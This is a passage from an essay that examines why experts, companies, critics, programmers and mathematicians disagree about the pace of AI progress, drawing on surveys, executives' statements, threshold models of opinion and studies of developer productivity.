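| AI can already design, run and publish a scientific study | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. If the staff had just been promoting their employer's product, we would expect them to have exaggerated its present abilities too. TecnoAndroid argues that the agreement also counts against a more innocent explanation, that staff are confident because they use better models, since better models should have affected their view of the present. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* notes that staff do have larger budgets for AI and often try models before release. But people inside a company who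 have watched several generations of models improve may have learned more about the speed of progress than about what AI can do now.

Self-persuasion could produce the same pattern, since the ambiguous evidence about 2030 leaves more room for wishful thinking, and so could selection.

Experience with AI seems to explain some of the gap between what Anthropic's staff and other Americans expect of it. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to be able to do at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Regular users in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 40% of their own work, which is 12 percentage points more than the average American worker expected but 35 points less than Anthropic's staff did.

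Some of the staff's beliefs don't suit their employer. Most expected American unemployment to exceed 12% by 2030, up from 4.2% now, while most workers in the public survey expected about 8% or less. A company that wants voters to leave it alone would be unlikely to promote the staff's forecast. Yet 95% of the staff expected Anthropic itself to employ more people within a year. Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about as strong among the staff as among the public. The two groups seem to disagree more about the technology than about how labour markets work.

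*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026) describes flaws in the comparison. The public sample came from an online panel that people had chosen to join. Between 12% and 21% of the sample answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. Counting the undecided would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. In a repeat survey in September, the public's figure rose from 39% to 44%.

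Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the survey, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its employees' views may help others prepare. That interpretation suits a company that was about to sell shares, but it may also be correct. To test the two explanations, researchers could survey new employees on their first day and again a year later, and check whether optimism grew more among those with more shares or those with more access to new models. Shares can't be the whole explanation, because experts elsewhere are also more positive than the public. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73% of AI experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. Academic experts also have careers in AI, which may influence their views.

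### Executives' changing forecasts about jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. A year later he described a gentler outcome, in which AI automates 90% of a job and people do the other 10%, producing about ten times as much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also warned about entry-level work, but in May 2026 he said he was delighted to have been wrong. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, pointed out that both companies were reportedly preparing to go public that year.

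Altman and Amodei each softened a claim about AI's impact but not their claims about its capabilities. Altman said that the industry had been roughly right about the technology and wrong about its social and economic effects. Amodei's gentler outcome still depends on extensive automation. If AI does 90% of the work in an occupation, everyone keeps their job only if demand for the work grows tenfold, since (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 1.

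In a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*, David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered two possible reasons why executives had changed their claims about AI and jobs. They may have noticed that the labour market wasn't changing as fast as they had expected, or they may have realised that saying their new product would destroy the economy was bad for business.

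Evidence supports both explanations. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab had found that, since ChatGPT's launch, there had been no significant change in the mix of occupations or in how long people from highly exposed jobs stay unemployed. Executives with no AI to sell also became less worried. In surveys by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to cut their workforce significantly fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. But public opinion of AI had been getting worse, and the companies needed permission to build data centres and hoped to avoid strict regulation. Because the evidence and the incentives changed at about the same time, the timing can't show which mattered more.

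Some executives still warned about job losses despite the share offerings. In the same week as Altman's remarks, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Amodei wrote in June that lasting job losses were still possible.

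Investors and the public also want to hear different things. Truthdig's critical article *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its models would soon match or exceed top human experts in most professional and scientific fields. In Truthdig's reading, the company implied it could compete for a market of $40 trillion a year, a figure based largely on knowledge workers' earnings. An executive selling shares therefore has a reason to emphasise to investors how much work AI can do, and to everyone else how many people will keep their jobs. Both messages could be true if demand grows enough.

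Employers who buy AI have their own incentives. Sophia Velastegui, formerly Microsoft's chief AI officer, told Axios that AI has become a convenient explanation for any staff cut. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted in 2025 that AI would replace half of American white-collar workers. Ford has since hired several hundred engineers because of concerns about the quality of work it had automated.

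### People who gain if AI disappoints

Established companies can lose customers if AI transforms office work. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, thinks automation will increase demand for workers by making their work cheaper. Box typically charges per user, so it would lose revenue if its customers employed fewer people. Levie may still be right, and what has happened to radiologists so far supports him.

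Researchers also compete for money and recruits. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta in 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves. He argues that language models alone will never reach human-level intelligence, and his investors stand to gain if he is right. But he said the same for years at Meta while it was spending billions of dollars on language models, so his new stake can't be the source of his opinion.

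The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, disclosed bets against the AI-related companies Nvidia and Palantir in November 2025. Later that month he launched a paid newsletter, in which he argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming that AI chips would last longer than they really would. He could profit from falling share prices and from readers who wanted to hear about a bubble. But his argument was about accounting rather than AI's capabilities, and a company can overpay for chips that run very capable models.

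Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who may be the best-known critic of language models, has books and a newsletter to sell. He more likely came to earn money from doubts he already held than adopted them for the money. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus traces one of his main doubts, about how neural networks handle unfamiliar situations, to an analysis he made in 1998, long before he had a newsletter. His reputation now also depends on that doubt being justified. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists and technologists except in menial work such as autocompleting code. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have made that remark outdated. He also predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within two or three years, which remains unsettled.

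Paying readers can make a critic's opinions less likely to change, even if the critic never thinks about money. Writers who attract subscribers by doubting AI, or by promoting it, risk losing them if they change their minds. As a result, the writers who remain prominent may be those whose views changed least. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect is among people who write about AI.

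Marcus also argues that people who warned that dangerous AI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity. Many of them wanted to slow the companies down. If he is right, a claim can benefit a company even when the person making it intended the opposite, so asking who benefits from a claim is a poor way to find out why someone made it.

### How much to discount an interested source

In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that YouGov ran for Anthropic in late 2025, only 15% trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about building and deploying AI, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* puts trust in independent experts at 43%. The question was about decisions, but people who distrust a company's decisions are likely to discount its factual claims too.

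They are partly right to, for the same reason that Ruth learns little from enthusiasts' announcements. Agreement among many employees also adds little evidence. About 1,200 of Anthropic's staff expected a Nobel-level discovery, but they work with the same models and colleagues, and the same employer hired them all, so their answers are far from 1,200 independent opinions.

A claim that goes against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, but that interest isn't always obvious. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* notes that the model had done too well on most of the company's tests for them to be informative, so this conclusion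 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The low estimate of the model's ability supported Anthropic's case that the model was safe, but anyone who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate their models' abilities would have mistaken it for an admission against the company's interest.

Listeners should be just as skeptical of statements they like. Someone who dismissed Altman's 2025 warning about jobs as hype has no reason to treat his 2026 retraction as candid, since Altman had a company to promote both times.

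A speaker's financial interest is a reason to trust their word less, but it doesn't make their claim false. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper published by Apple researchers in June 2025, reported that AI models designed to reason step by step failed completely on puzzles above a certain difficulty. Some enthusiasts replied that Apple was behind in building such models and had reason to belittle them. That may have been true, but it didn't show whether the result was right. Alex Lawsen, who works on AI policy, raised a better objection, which anyone could check. Some of the puzzles required moving six or more pairs of characters across a river in a boat that held three, which is impossible under the puzzle's rules. His objection didn't apply to the results on the other puzzles, which had to be checked separately.

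## How opinion shifts among programmers and mathematicians

Most people learn how good AI is from their colleagues, even though anyone can check an answer to a river-crossing puzzle. Relying on colleagues is usually sensible, but it means a profession's public opinion of AI can differ from what its members privately think, and can change suddenly even if few of them have changed their minds.

### How a group can seem surer than its members

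Suppose 40 of a company's 100 programmers think AI coding tools are worthless and the other 60 find them useful. Thirty of the 40 say what they think. Only six of the 60 do, because the rest worry that colleagues will think them lazy. A new recruit who asks around hears 36 opinions, 30 of which (83%) are against the tools, even though most of the programmers find them useful.

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls this kind of concealment preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want because of how others would react. He calls it knowledge falsification when they misrepresent what they believe. Nobody can then tell how many others secretly agree with them. Kuran thinks this is why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

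Deference can turn a false impression into a real opinion. The recruit has good reason to respect 30 experienced colleagues, and may adopt what seems to be their view and then repeat it to the next recruit. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, who wrote the essay on weak arguments with Joshua May, think both processes affect intellectuals' opinions of AI. They consider it natural and probably rational to accept criticisms that high-status people in one's network endorse. They also think that opposing AI has become a way to show moral seriousness, and that dissenters risk a pile-on. They offer no data on how often this happens. The same pressures could produce false enthusiasm at a company whose managers want to hear that AI is working.

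*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, shows how abruptly such a situation can change. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join in, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end after one broken window. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob and the second as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

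Suppose 100 programmers all privately think AI tools are useful. Ten will say so whatever others do, 20 will once 15 people have, 30 will once 30 have, and 40 will once 60 have. At first, only the ten speak. Then five of the 20 get a manager who likes AI and decide to speak up regardless. That makes 15, so the rest of the 20 join in and bring the total to 30. The group of 30 then joins, which makes 60, and the last 40 follow. Public support has risen from 10% to 100%, though no one thinks more highly of the tools than before.

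Opposition to AI can spread through a group even when not everyone has seen convincing new evidence, so a sudden change in what people say is a poor guide to when, or whether, they changed their minds. Anonymous surveys are better, especially if researchers question the same people more than once.

### When opposition becomes moral

People face more pressure to agree with their group when it treats a question as one of right and wrong. Psychologists use the term "moralization" for the change from a preference to a moral conviction. In a working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues analysed about 70,000 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found moral language about AI at levels comparable to those for vaccines and genetically modified organisms.

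They then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal work and romantic companionship. Only a minority (between 6% and 44%) opposed AI outright, but most of these opponents gave answers that suggest a moral conviction. They would object even if AI proved beneficial, no matter how little it was used, and they thought it wrong everywhere. Attitudes to different uses were also so closely related that a single score described them best, so someone who objected to AI-generated art probably objected to AI in law too.

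Some participants returned 75 or 573 days later for a task in which using AI would benefit them. Those who had earlier scored one standard deviation above average on moralization used it 42% less. Using AI less can't have caused the earlier scores, but something else, such as a bad experience with a chatbot, could have caused both.

The task measured use of AI, so it doesn't show that moral opponents underrate what AI can do. But the researchers found that people with moral objections usually defended them in practical terms. Someone who objects on principle but argues that chatbots make things up has a reason to keep believing that even after chatbots become more accurate. This would be motivated reasoning about what AI can do, and it could affect people whose jobs and status are safe. However, a person can sincerely believe both that companies stole artists' work and that the resulting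 pictures are bad. Someone who says no benefit would change their mind may just not believe in the imagined benefit.

Moral opposition to AI is not a mistake in itself, and Oldemburgo de Mello grants that it could be reasonable. Inzlicht is less patient in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), where he complains that otherwise smart people "lose their minds" when someone says anything appreciative about AI. If he is right, some people who appreciate AI will have learned to keep quiet.

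### Programmers

Programmers have adopted AI faster than they have come to trust it. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. But 46% distrusted the accuracy of the tools' output, up from 31%, and only 33% trusted it. In January 2026 Sonar, which sells code-checking software, reported that 72% of developers who had tried AI tools used them daily, but 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly. Sonar benefits from such distrust, and careful programmers don't fully trust human-written code either.

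These figures don't fit the idea that programmers refuse to look at the evidence. People who use a tool every day see its mistakes as well as its successes, and as use spreads, the users include more people who were never keen on it. A programmer can also distrust today's output and still think the tools are improving quickly, so surveys of trust are weak evidence of whether programmers accept claims of rapid progress.

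Several well-known programmers publicly changed their minds in the winter of 2025–26. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a program for training a small chatbot and said that AI agents had been more hindrance than help in writing it. In January he wrote on X that he had done about 80% of his coding by hand or with autocomplete in November, but had left about 80% to agents in December. He attributed the change to a recent jump in the models' ability. He also admitted that telling a machine in English what to write hurt his ego a bit, but this didn't stop him from changing his mind.

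David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, said in mid-2025 that when AI wrote his code he could feel competence draining out of his fingers. By January 2026 he was recommending AI agents, which he thought had become much better because of stronger models and tools that let them work on their own. Linus Torvalds, who created the operating system Linux, called AI 90% marketing in 2024. In January 2026 he said that AI had written part of his hobby project, in a programming language he didn't know well. A person can use AI for a hobby and still think that companies exaggerate, so this is a smaller change than it may seem.

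All three had used newer tools on their own work, and none said that an argument or a benchmark had persuaded them. Donald Knuth similarly changed his mind after AI solved a problem he knew well. But people who explain why they changed their minds may not mention that they wanted to avoid seeming old-fashioned, and programmers who try the new tools and remain unimpressed get less attention. The three cases are better evidence of what can persuade an expert than of how many experts it has persuaded.

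Famous programmers also risked less by speaking early. Nobody would conclude from Torvalds's use of AI that he can't program, but less famous engineers risk the competence penalty. In Granovetter's terms, famous programmers have low thresholds, and each one who speaks makes it easier for others to follow.

In May 2026, Mark Seemann, who has programmed for decades, considered whether motivated reasoning was influencing his articles against the use of AI in software development. In those articles, he accepted what the systems can do but criticised their use on grounds such as safety and correctness. One possible bias was that he had become a programmer because he likes solving puzzles, and he didn't want to manage machines that solve them for him. Another was money, which mattered to him a little, but he was approaching retirement age and expected to get by.

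Seemann thinks that AI will probably advance very quickly and that most of his worries will turn out not to matter. But he reasons that even if 90% are irrelevant, one may still point to a real problem. His case shows how a threat to someone's identity can influence which questions they ask about AI without lowering their estimate of its abilities.

Arvind Narayanan thinks professions react differently to AI partly because of the AI products themselves. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Princeton's 'AI Snake Oil' author says the real fear isn't thinking machines*, he says programmers can work with AI step by step. They ask it to find a bug, test its suggestion, and keep or reject it. An artist who types a prompt gets a finished picture, which seems to skip the part of the work the artist cares about.

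On this account, two people could agree completely about what AI can do, yet one could welcome it while the other felt robbed. Narayanan also thinks that public opposition combines several concerns, including fear of job loss, anger at billionaires and worry about the environment. If so, a survey that only measures whether people are for or against AI will group very different opinions together. His view is in some tension with the moralization study's use of a single score, although people can share a general hostility to AI for different reasons.

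### What mathematicians said as AI improved

Mathematicians have had less time than programmers to get used to AI, and mathematics offers unusually clear tests of AI's ability. In February 2026, Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, said he thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea. According to The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'* (2026), participants at a Stanford symposium in late April roughly agreed that AI was already changing mathematics, but they thought the hardest parts, such as defining the right concepts and deciding which questions matter, remained human.

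In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, which mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. In July three researchers described a test of an AI system called Danus. One of them, Ronnie Cheng, had finished a paper in combinatorics and gave Danus the same project before releasing the paper. Danus found an equivalent proof without seeing his. That summer a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid updated the essay *AI in mathematics 2026*. Only seven weeks before the update, it had been common to think that AI could carry out mathematical work but not choose its direction. By the time of the update, Jacob Tsimerman had received a Fields Medal and announced that he was going to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

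First Proof provides more controlled evidence. In this project, mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but never posted online. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that experts judged four AI systems' solutions to a second batch of ten such problems. At least one system produced solutions to seven of them that needed at most minor revisions. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded the project, and that their donations went toward research grants for the referees. This funding is a reason to check the referees' verdicts, which other mathematicians can do by reading the proofs.

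On September 8 OpenAI announced that thousands of its agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the Millennium Prize problems. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called this a milestone in the history of mathematics but raised questions about authorship and credit. The computer-checked Riemann proof in November made AI's ability even harder to dispute, and most of the argument was about other questions, such as whether a proof that nobody can read counts as a proof.

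Disputes over credit were already bitter. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing of his research, and of copying an approach he and Levent Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

In June, three months before that dispute, a group of mathematicians, philosophers and others had published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It says that credit and responsibility must stay with people, because AI "may obscure, but does not replace" the human labour behind a result. It also says that authors who use AI should disclose it, answer for every error, and try to find the earlier work that the AI drew on. A cynic could call this a profession protecting its status,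 and Kumar and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. But the rules would also make mathematicians take the blame for a machine's mistakes, which someone interested only in prestige would avoid. A person can also refuse to list an AI system as an author while agreeing that it found the proof.

The 25 Fields medallists, who won their medals between 1978 and 2026, published their statement three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. They accepted that AI can solve major problems and noted that its mathematical abilities had risen sharply within a few months, according to Vedomosti's *Ведущие математики мира заявили об опасности ИИ для науки* (2026). They complained that companies rush to announce solutions before taking the time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas and cite earlier work.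 They also feared that mathematicians would stop passing on their knowledge to the next generation, and that AI's ideas would never be fully developed without people to work on them.

Some researchers share the worry about rushed results but disagree about the remedy. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) includes the argument that using AI on famous problems isn't harmful in itself, and that anyone with access to the models can now do it even if the companies stop.

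### Silence and tipping among mathematicians

The response to Weinreich's essay shows how quickly private opinions can become an organisation. He wrote the first draft in late July, arguing for total opposition to AI at a time when he thought the leading voices either welcomed it or considered it inevitable. About 150 mathematicians emailed him over the next six weeks, and on September 9 more than 100 launched the Association for Human Mathematics. By late September it had about 700 members, and 8,000 people had endorsed the medallists' statement. The Leiden Declaration had more than 2,400 signatures by mid-June, and its website later listed 4,487.

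We would expect this if many mathematicians had kept their opposition private until they learned that others shared it. But OpenAI's announcement on September 8 also gave everyone a new reason to object at the same time. According to Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, mathematicians were already preparing the association before then, so the announcement can't have caused the whole movement. Nobody surveyed the 8,000 endorsers in the spring, so we can't tell how many changed their minds and how many only became willing to sign.

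Weinreich also predicts that mathematicians soon won't want their names associated with AI, and suggests that some call themselves "AI vegan". He wants departments to reserve jobs for people who avoid AI and to give more weight to papers written without it when deciding on promotions. These policies would help mathematicians who dislike AI resist the pressure to use it, but would also give those who like it a reason to keep quiet.

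Some early-career mathematicians already hide what they think or do about AI, as Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) found in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. Their survey collected anonymous answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Anyone eligible who heard of the survey could answer, and the researchers warn against treating it as rigorous science.

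One respondent hopes for more agreement about AI's abilities so as not to have to use it "shamefully" and alone. Another suspects that colleagues disclose less AI use than they should. Others feel the opposite pressure. One has an advisor who expects students to use AI heavily, and another says some of the rhetoric is openly hostile to mathematicians who don't embrace AI. A third reports that many people in their department are angry "behind closed doors". Whether young mathematicians hide enthusiasm or dislike therefore seems to depend on whom they work with. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the written answers, which is enough to show that some people hide each view, but not how many.

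One respondent would prefer never to use AI but feels obliged to because others are using it to work faster, and would gladly follow a rule limiting its use if the whole field adopted one. This is a threshold like those in Granovetter's model, applied to using AI instead of talking about it. A department full of such people could end up using AI heavily although none of them wanted to, and an outsider would see the rising use but not the reluctance.

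### Whether the objections moved from ability to value

In the spring of 2026, prominent mathematicians were still pointing to the limits of AI's abilities. By September they were mostly saying what companies shouldn't do with it. An unfriendly observer could conclude that they had wanted to object to AI all along, and chose new grounds when they lost the old ones. Another possible explanation is that mathematicians had always cared more about understanding than about answers.

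If the unfriendly account is right, the people who now object on grounds of value should be the same people who used to doubt AI's ability. If the friendly account is right, we should find the same objections made when AI was still weak, or made by people who never doubted its ability.

The value is older than the technology. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that his profession should measure its success by whether people understand mathematics better, and that it had no quota of theorems to meet. Both Tao and Weinreich cite him. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes much of the community as "returning" to Thurston's view, which suggests that some had drifted away from it. Universities and journals had been rewarding mathematicians for proving theorems, and many mathematicians competed to prove them first.

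Work on the Leiden Declaration also began before AI's most striking results. The Declaration grew out of a conference in September 2025 and eight months of drafting. Many newspapers presented it as a reaction to OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture, which the company had announced two weeks earlier. Michael Harris, a Columbia University mathematician who helped write the Declaration, rejects this account in *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*. He says the group had been discussing a release date for more than a month and had no advance notice of OpenAI's plans. He also denies that its members acted out of fear, and says at least some of them felt something closer to outrage and disgust.

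The dates support Harris's first point. His second is harder to accept as a claim about mathematicians in general, since many young ones report fear, and a person can be both outraged and afraid. The Declaration also includes doubts about AI's ability. One of its recommendations to policymakers is "Don't believe the hype", because companies have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. So in June the same people were objecting on both grounds, and nothing suggests that either objection was a pretext for the other.

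The record is clearer for some individuals, such as Terence Tao, who never relied on denying AI's abilities. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao was excited about the opportunities in April, while his fellow Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh agreed that AI's impact would be large but worried about losing direct experience of mathematical understanding. Tao had also appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. In September, Howlett reports, Tao wrote that the situation had deteriorated markedly and that companies were racing to build powerful AI whatever its value to society. He thought AI was capable throughout but moved from approval to concern, which is the opposite of what the unfriendly account predicts. Weinreich likewise wrote in his first public argument that the technology was "clearly here".

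Tao's essay also suggests why the subject of debate changed when it did. He divides the question of how mathematicians should respond to AI into what AI can do and what mathematics is for, and notes that most public debate, including much of his own, had been about the first. If AI couldn't do research, mathematicians could carry on as before and leave the second question to philosophers. Once it can, they have to decide what they want from a proof besides correctness. We would therefore expect the argument to move from what AI can do to what mathematics is for, even if everyone had been sincere from the start.

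The timing therefore doesn't show which of the two accounts is right. For the people whose earlier views are on record, the evidence favours sincerity. The unfriendly account may still be true of some of the thousands who signed statements without having written anything on the subject before. To find out, researchers could compare what the signatories said about AI's ability before May 2026 with what they say now, and ask them whether they would drop their objections if AI turned out to be much weaker than it seems.

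Brandenberger and colleagues can't settle this because they didn't ask how capable respondents thought AI was, an omission one respondent complained about. This person had tried AI, found it "deeply incompetent" at original research, and suggested that mathematicians who praise it are crediting it with their own ideas out of modesty. They also objected to AI on ethical grounds, like the opponents in the moralization study whose objections went together. But few of the published answers are like this one. Many respondents are afraid that AI will solve a problem they have spent months on, which makes sense only if they think it can.

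The early-career mathematicians also have more to lose than tenured professors. Of the 266 who answered a question about their future, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Nearly all of them answered before OpenAI released more than 700 further solutions on October 6. If large stakes usually made people deny AI's abilities, we would expect much more denial in this group. Perhaps the evidence in mathematics has become too clear to deny, as the model of belief described earlier would predict, or perhaps those who still doubted AI were less interested in the survey.

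Mathematicians' wishful thinking may now be about what work will remain for them. Several prominent mathematicians, including Tao, expect people to gain prestige by checking AI's proofs, explaining them and fitting them into the rest of mathematics, which they call digestion. One young respondent suspected that mathematicians were "deluding ourselves slightly", since the idea came mostly from people with tenure and nobody was likely to fund such work on a large scale. Weinreich thinks that checking large numbers of machine-written papers sounds boring, and that companies will offer machines to do that too. When AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, Tao posted an explanation of where it might have come from and disclosed that he was reporting ideas he had obtained from AI.

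## Reasons for doubt that need no motive, and how to tell the difference

A mathematician who tried AI in the spring of 2026 could disagree completely with one who tried it that autumn, even if neither had a stake in the answer and both accurately described what they saw. Many disputes about AI progress may have ordinary causes like this difference in timing, and anyone who suspects a hidden motive should rule them out first.

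### Outdated experience

METR rates the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), lists the horizons of several well-known models. The horizon was four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Someone who gave up on chatbots after trying GPT-4 therefore remembers a system with 1/180 of the time horizon of Opus 4.6.

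Opus 4.6 solved so many of METR's hardest tasks that its true horizon could be anywhere from five to 66 hours, and Lee warns that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. But even five hours is 75 times GPT-4's horizon.

If the horizon doubles every d months, someone relying on experience that is m months old underestimates it by a factor of 2^(m/d). In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) puts the doubling time at about seven months since 2019, and at three to four months since 2024. An estimate based on year-old experience is therefore too low by a factor of about 3.3 if the doubling time is seven months, and by a factor of eight if it is four months.

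Progress can also seem sudden to a user. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in January that the newest coding models had improved only incrementally but had crossed an "invisible capability line", after which many harder problems became solvable. A programmer who found the tools useless in October 2025 may have been right at the time but would have been wrong to hold the same opinion a few months later.

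People who use only free products often see weaker models than paying customers do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search. OpenAI has subscriptions to sell, but the claim is plausible. Even paying customers don't see everything, because companies use some models internally before releasing them. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress hadn't sped up. Data on unreleased models undermined that argument, but outsiders didn't have those data until METR reported on them.

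A doubter can correct an outdated impression by giving a current model a task they know well. Enthusiasts can abuse this advice by answering every failure with a suggestion to try a newer model, so that no failure ever counts against their claims. It would be fairer for both sides to agree on the task and the model beforehand and then accept the result.

### Uneven abilities

Two people can also disagree because they gave the same model different tasks. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Yet the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got only 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. In early 2026 a tester asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and 42 recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to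 be washed.

A person who can't read a clock almost certainly can't win an Olympiad medal. Someone who sees an AI system fail at an easy task and concludes that it must be worse at hard ones is applying a rule that has worked for the people they have met. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they see a system write a brilliant proof and assume that it must also have common sense.

Newer models are more dependable but still uneven. In November 2026 Kelly and colleagues published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of them correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

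AI models can also be weak at understanding what users want. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what people are asking for, and that most of the reactions he saw were negative. Users who can specify a problem exactly will get much more out of such a model than users who can't, so the two groups can disagree about how good it is without either being biased.

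### Misplaced distrust and misplaced trust

People tend to lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, participants could earn money by relying on accurate forecasts, such as predictions of how well business students would do. Those who had seen a statistical model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less willing to rely on it than those who hadn't. This was true even of people who had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

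A model that predicts students' grades did not threaten those participants' careers. One explanation is that people expect a human to learn from a mistake but a machine to repeat it. That belief is reasonable about a fixed formula but less so about an AI model, which its developer will probably replace within months.

People also trust machines too much. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, cite research on retail managers who ignored good recommendations from software, and on radiologists who were led away from correct diagnoses by wrong AI outputs. In their mathematical model, a worker has to divide limited effort among projects that AI helps with. If the worker underrates the AI, a better system still raises output, but more slowly than it could. If the worker overrates it, a better system can reduce output, because the worker stops checking too soon.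 Either mistake could lead a manager to think AI had hardly improved.

Qi and Wang also mention a 2025 survey by GoTo in which 62% of employees called AI significantly overhyped and 86% said they weren't using AI tools to their full potential. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% gave both answers. Those people may be right about the hype, but they were judging tools they weren't using fully.

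METR's 2025 trial of experienced software developers is the best-known case of people overestimating how much AI helped them. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them about 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

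Sceptics had good reason to cite this result in 2025, but the developers were using tools from early that year. In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up in which developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took about 4% less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. The follow-up probably understated the benefit, since some developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Someone who cites only the 2025 result today is relying on outdated evidence, but that result still shows that developers' sincere reports that AI saves them time can be badly wrong.

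### Benchmarks and real work

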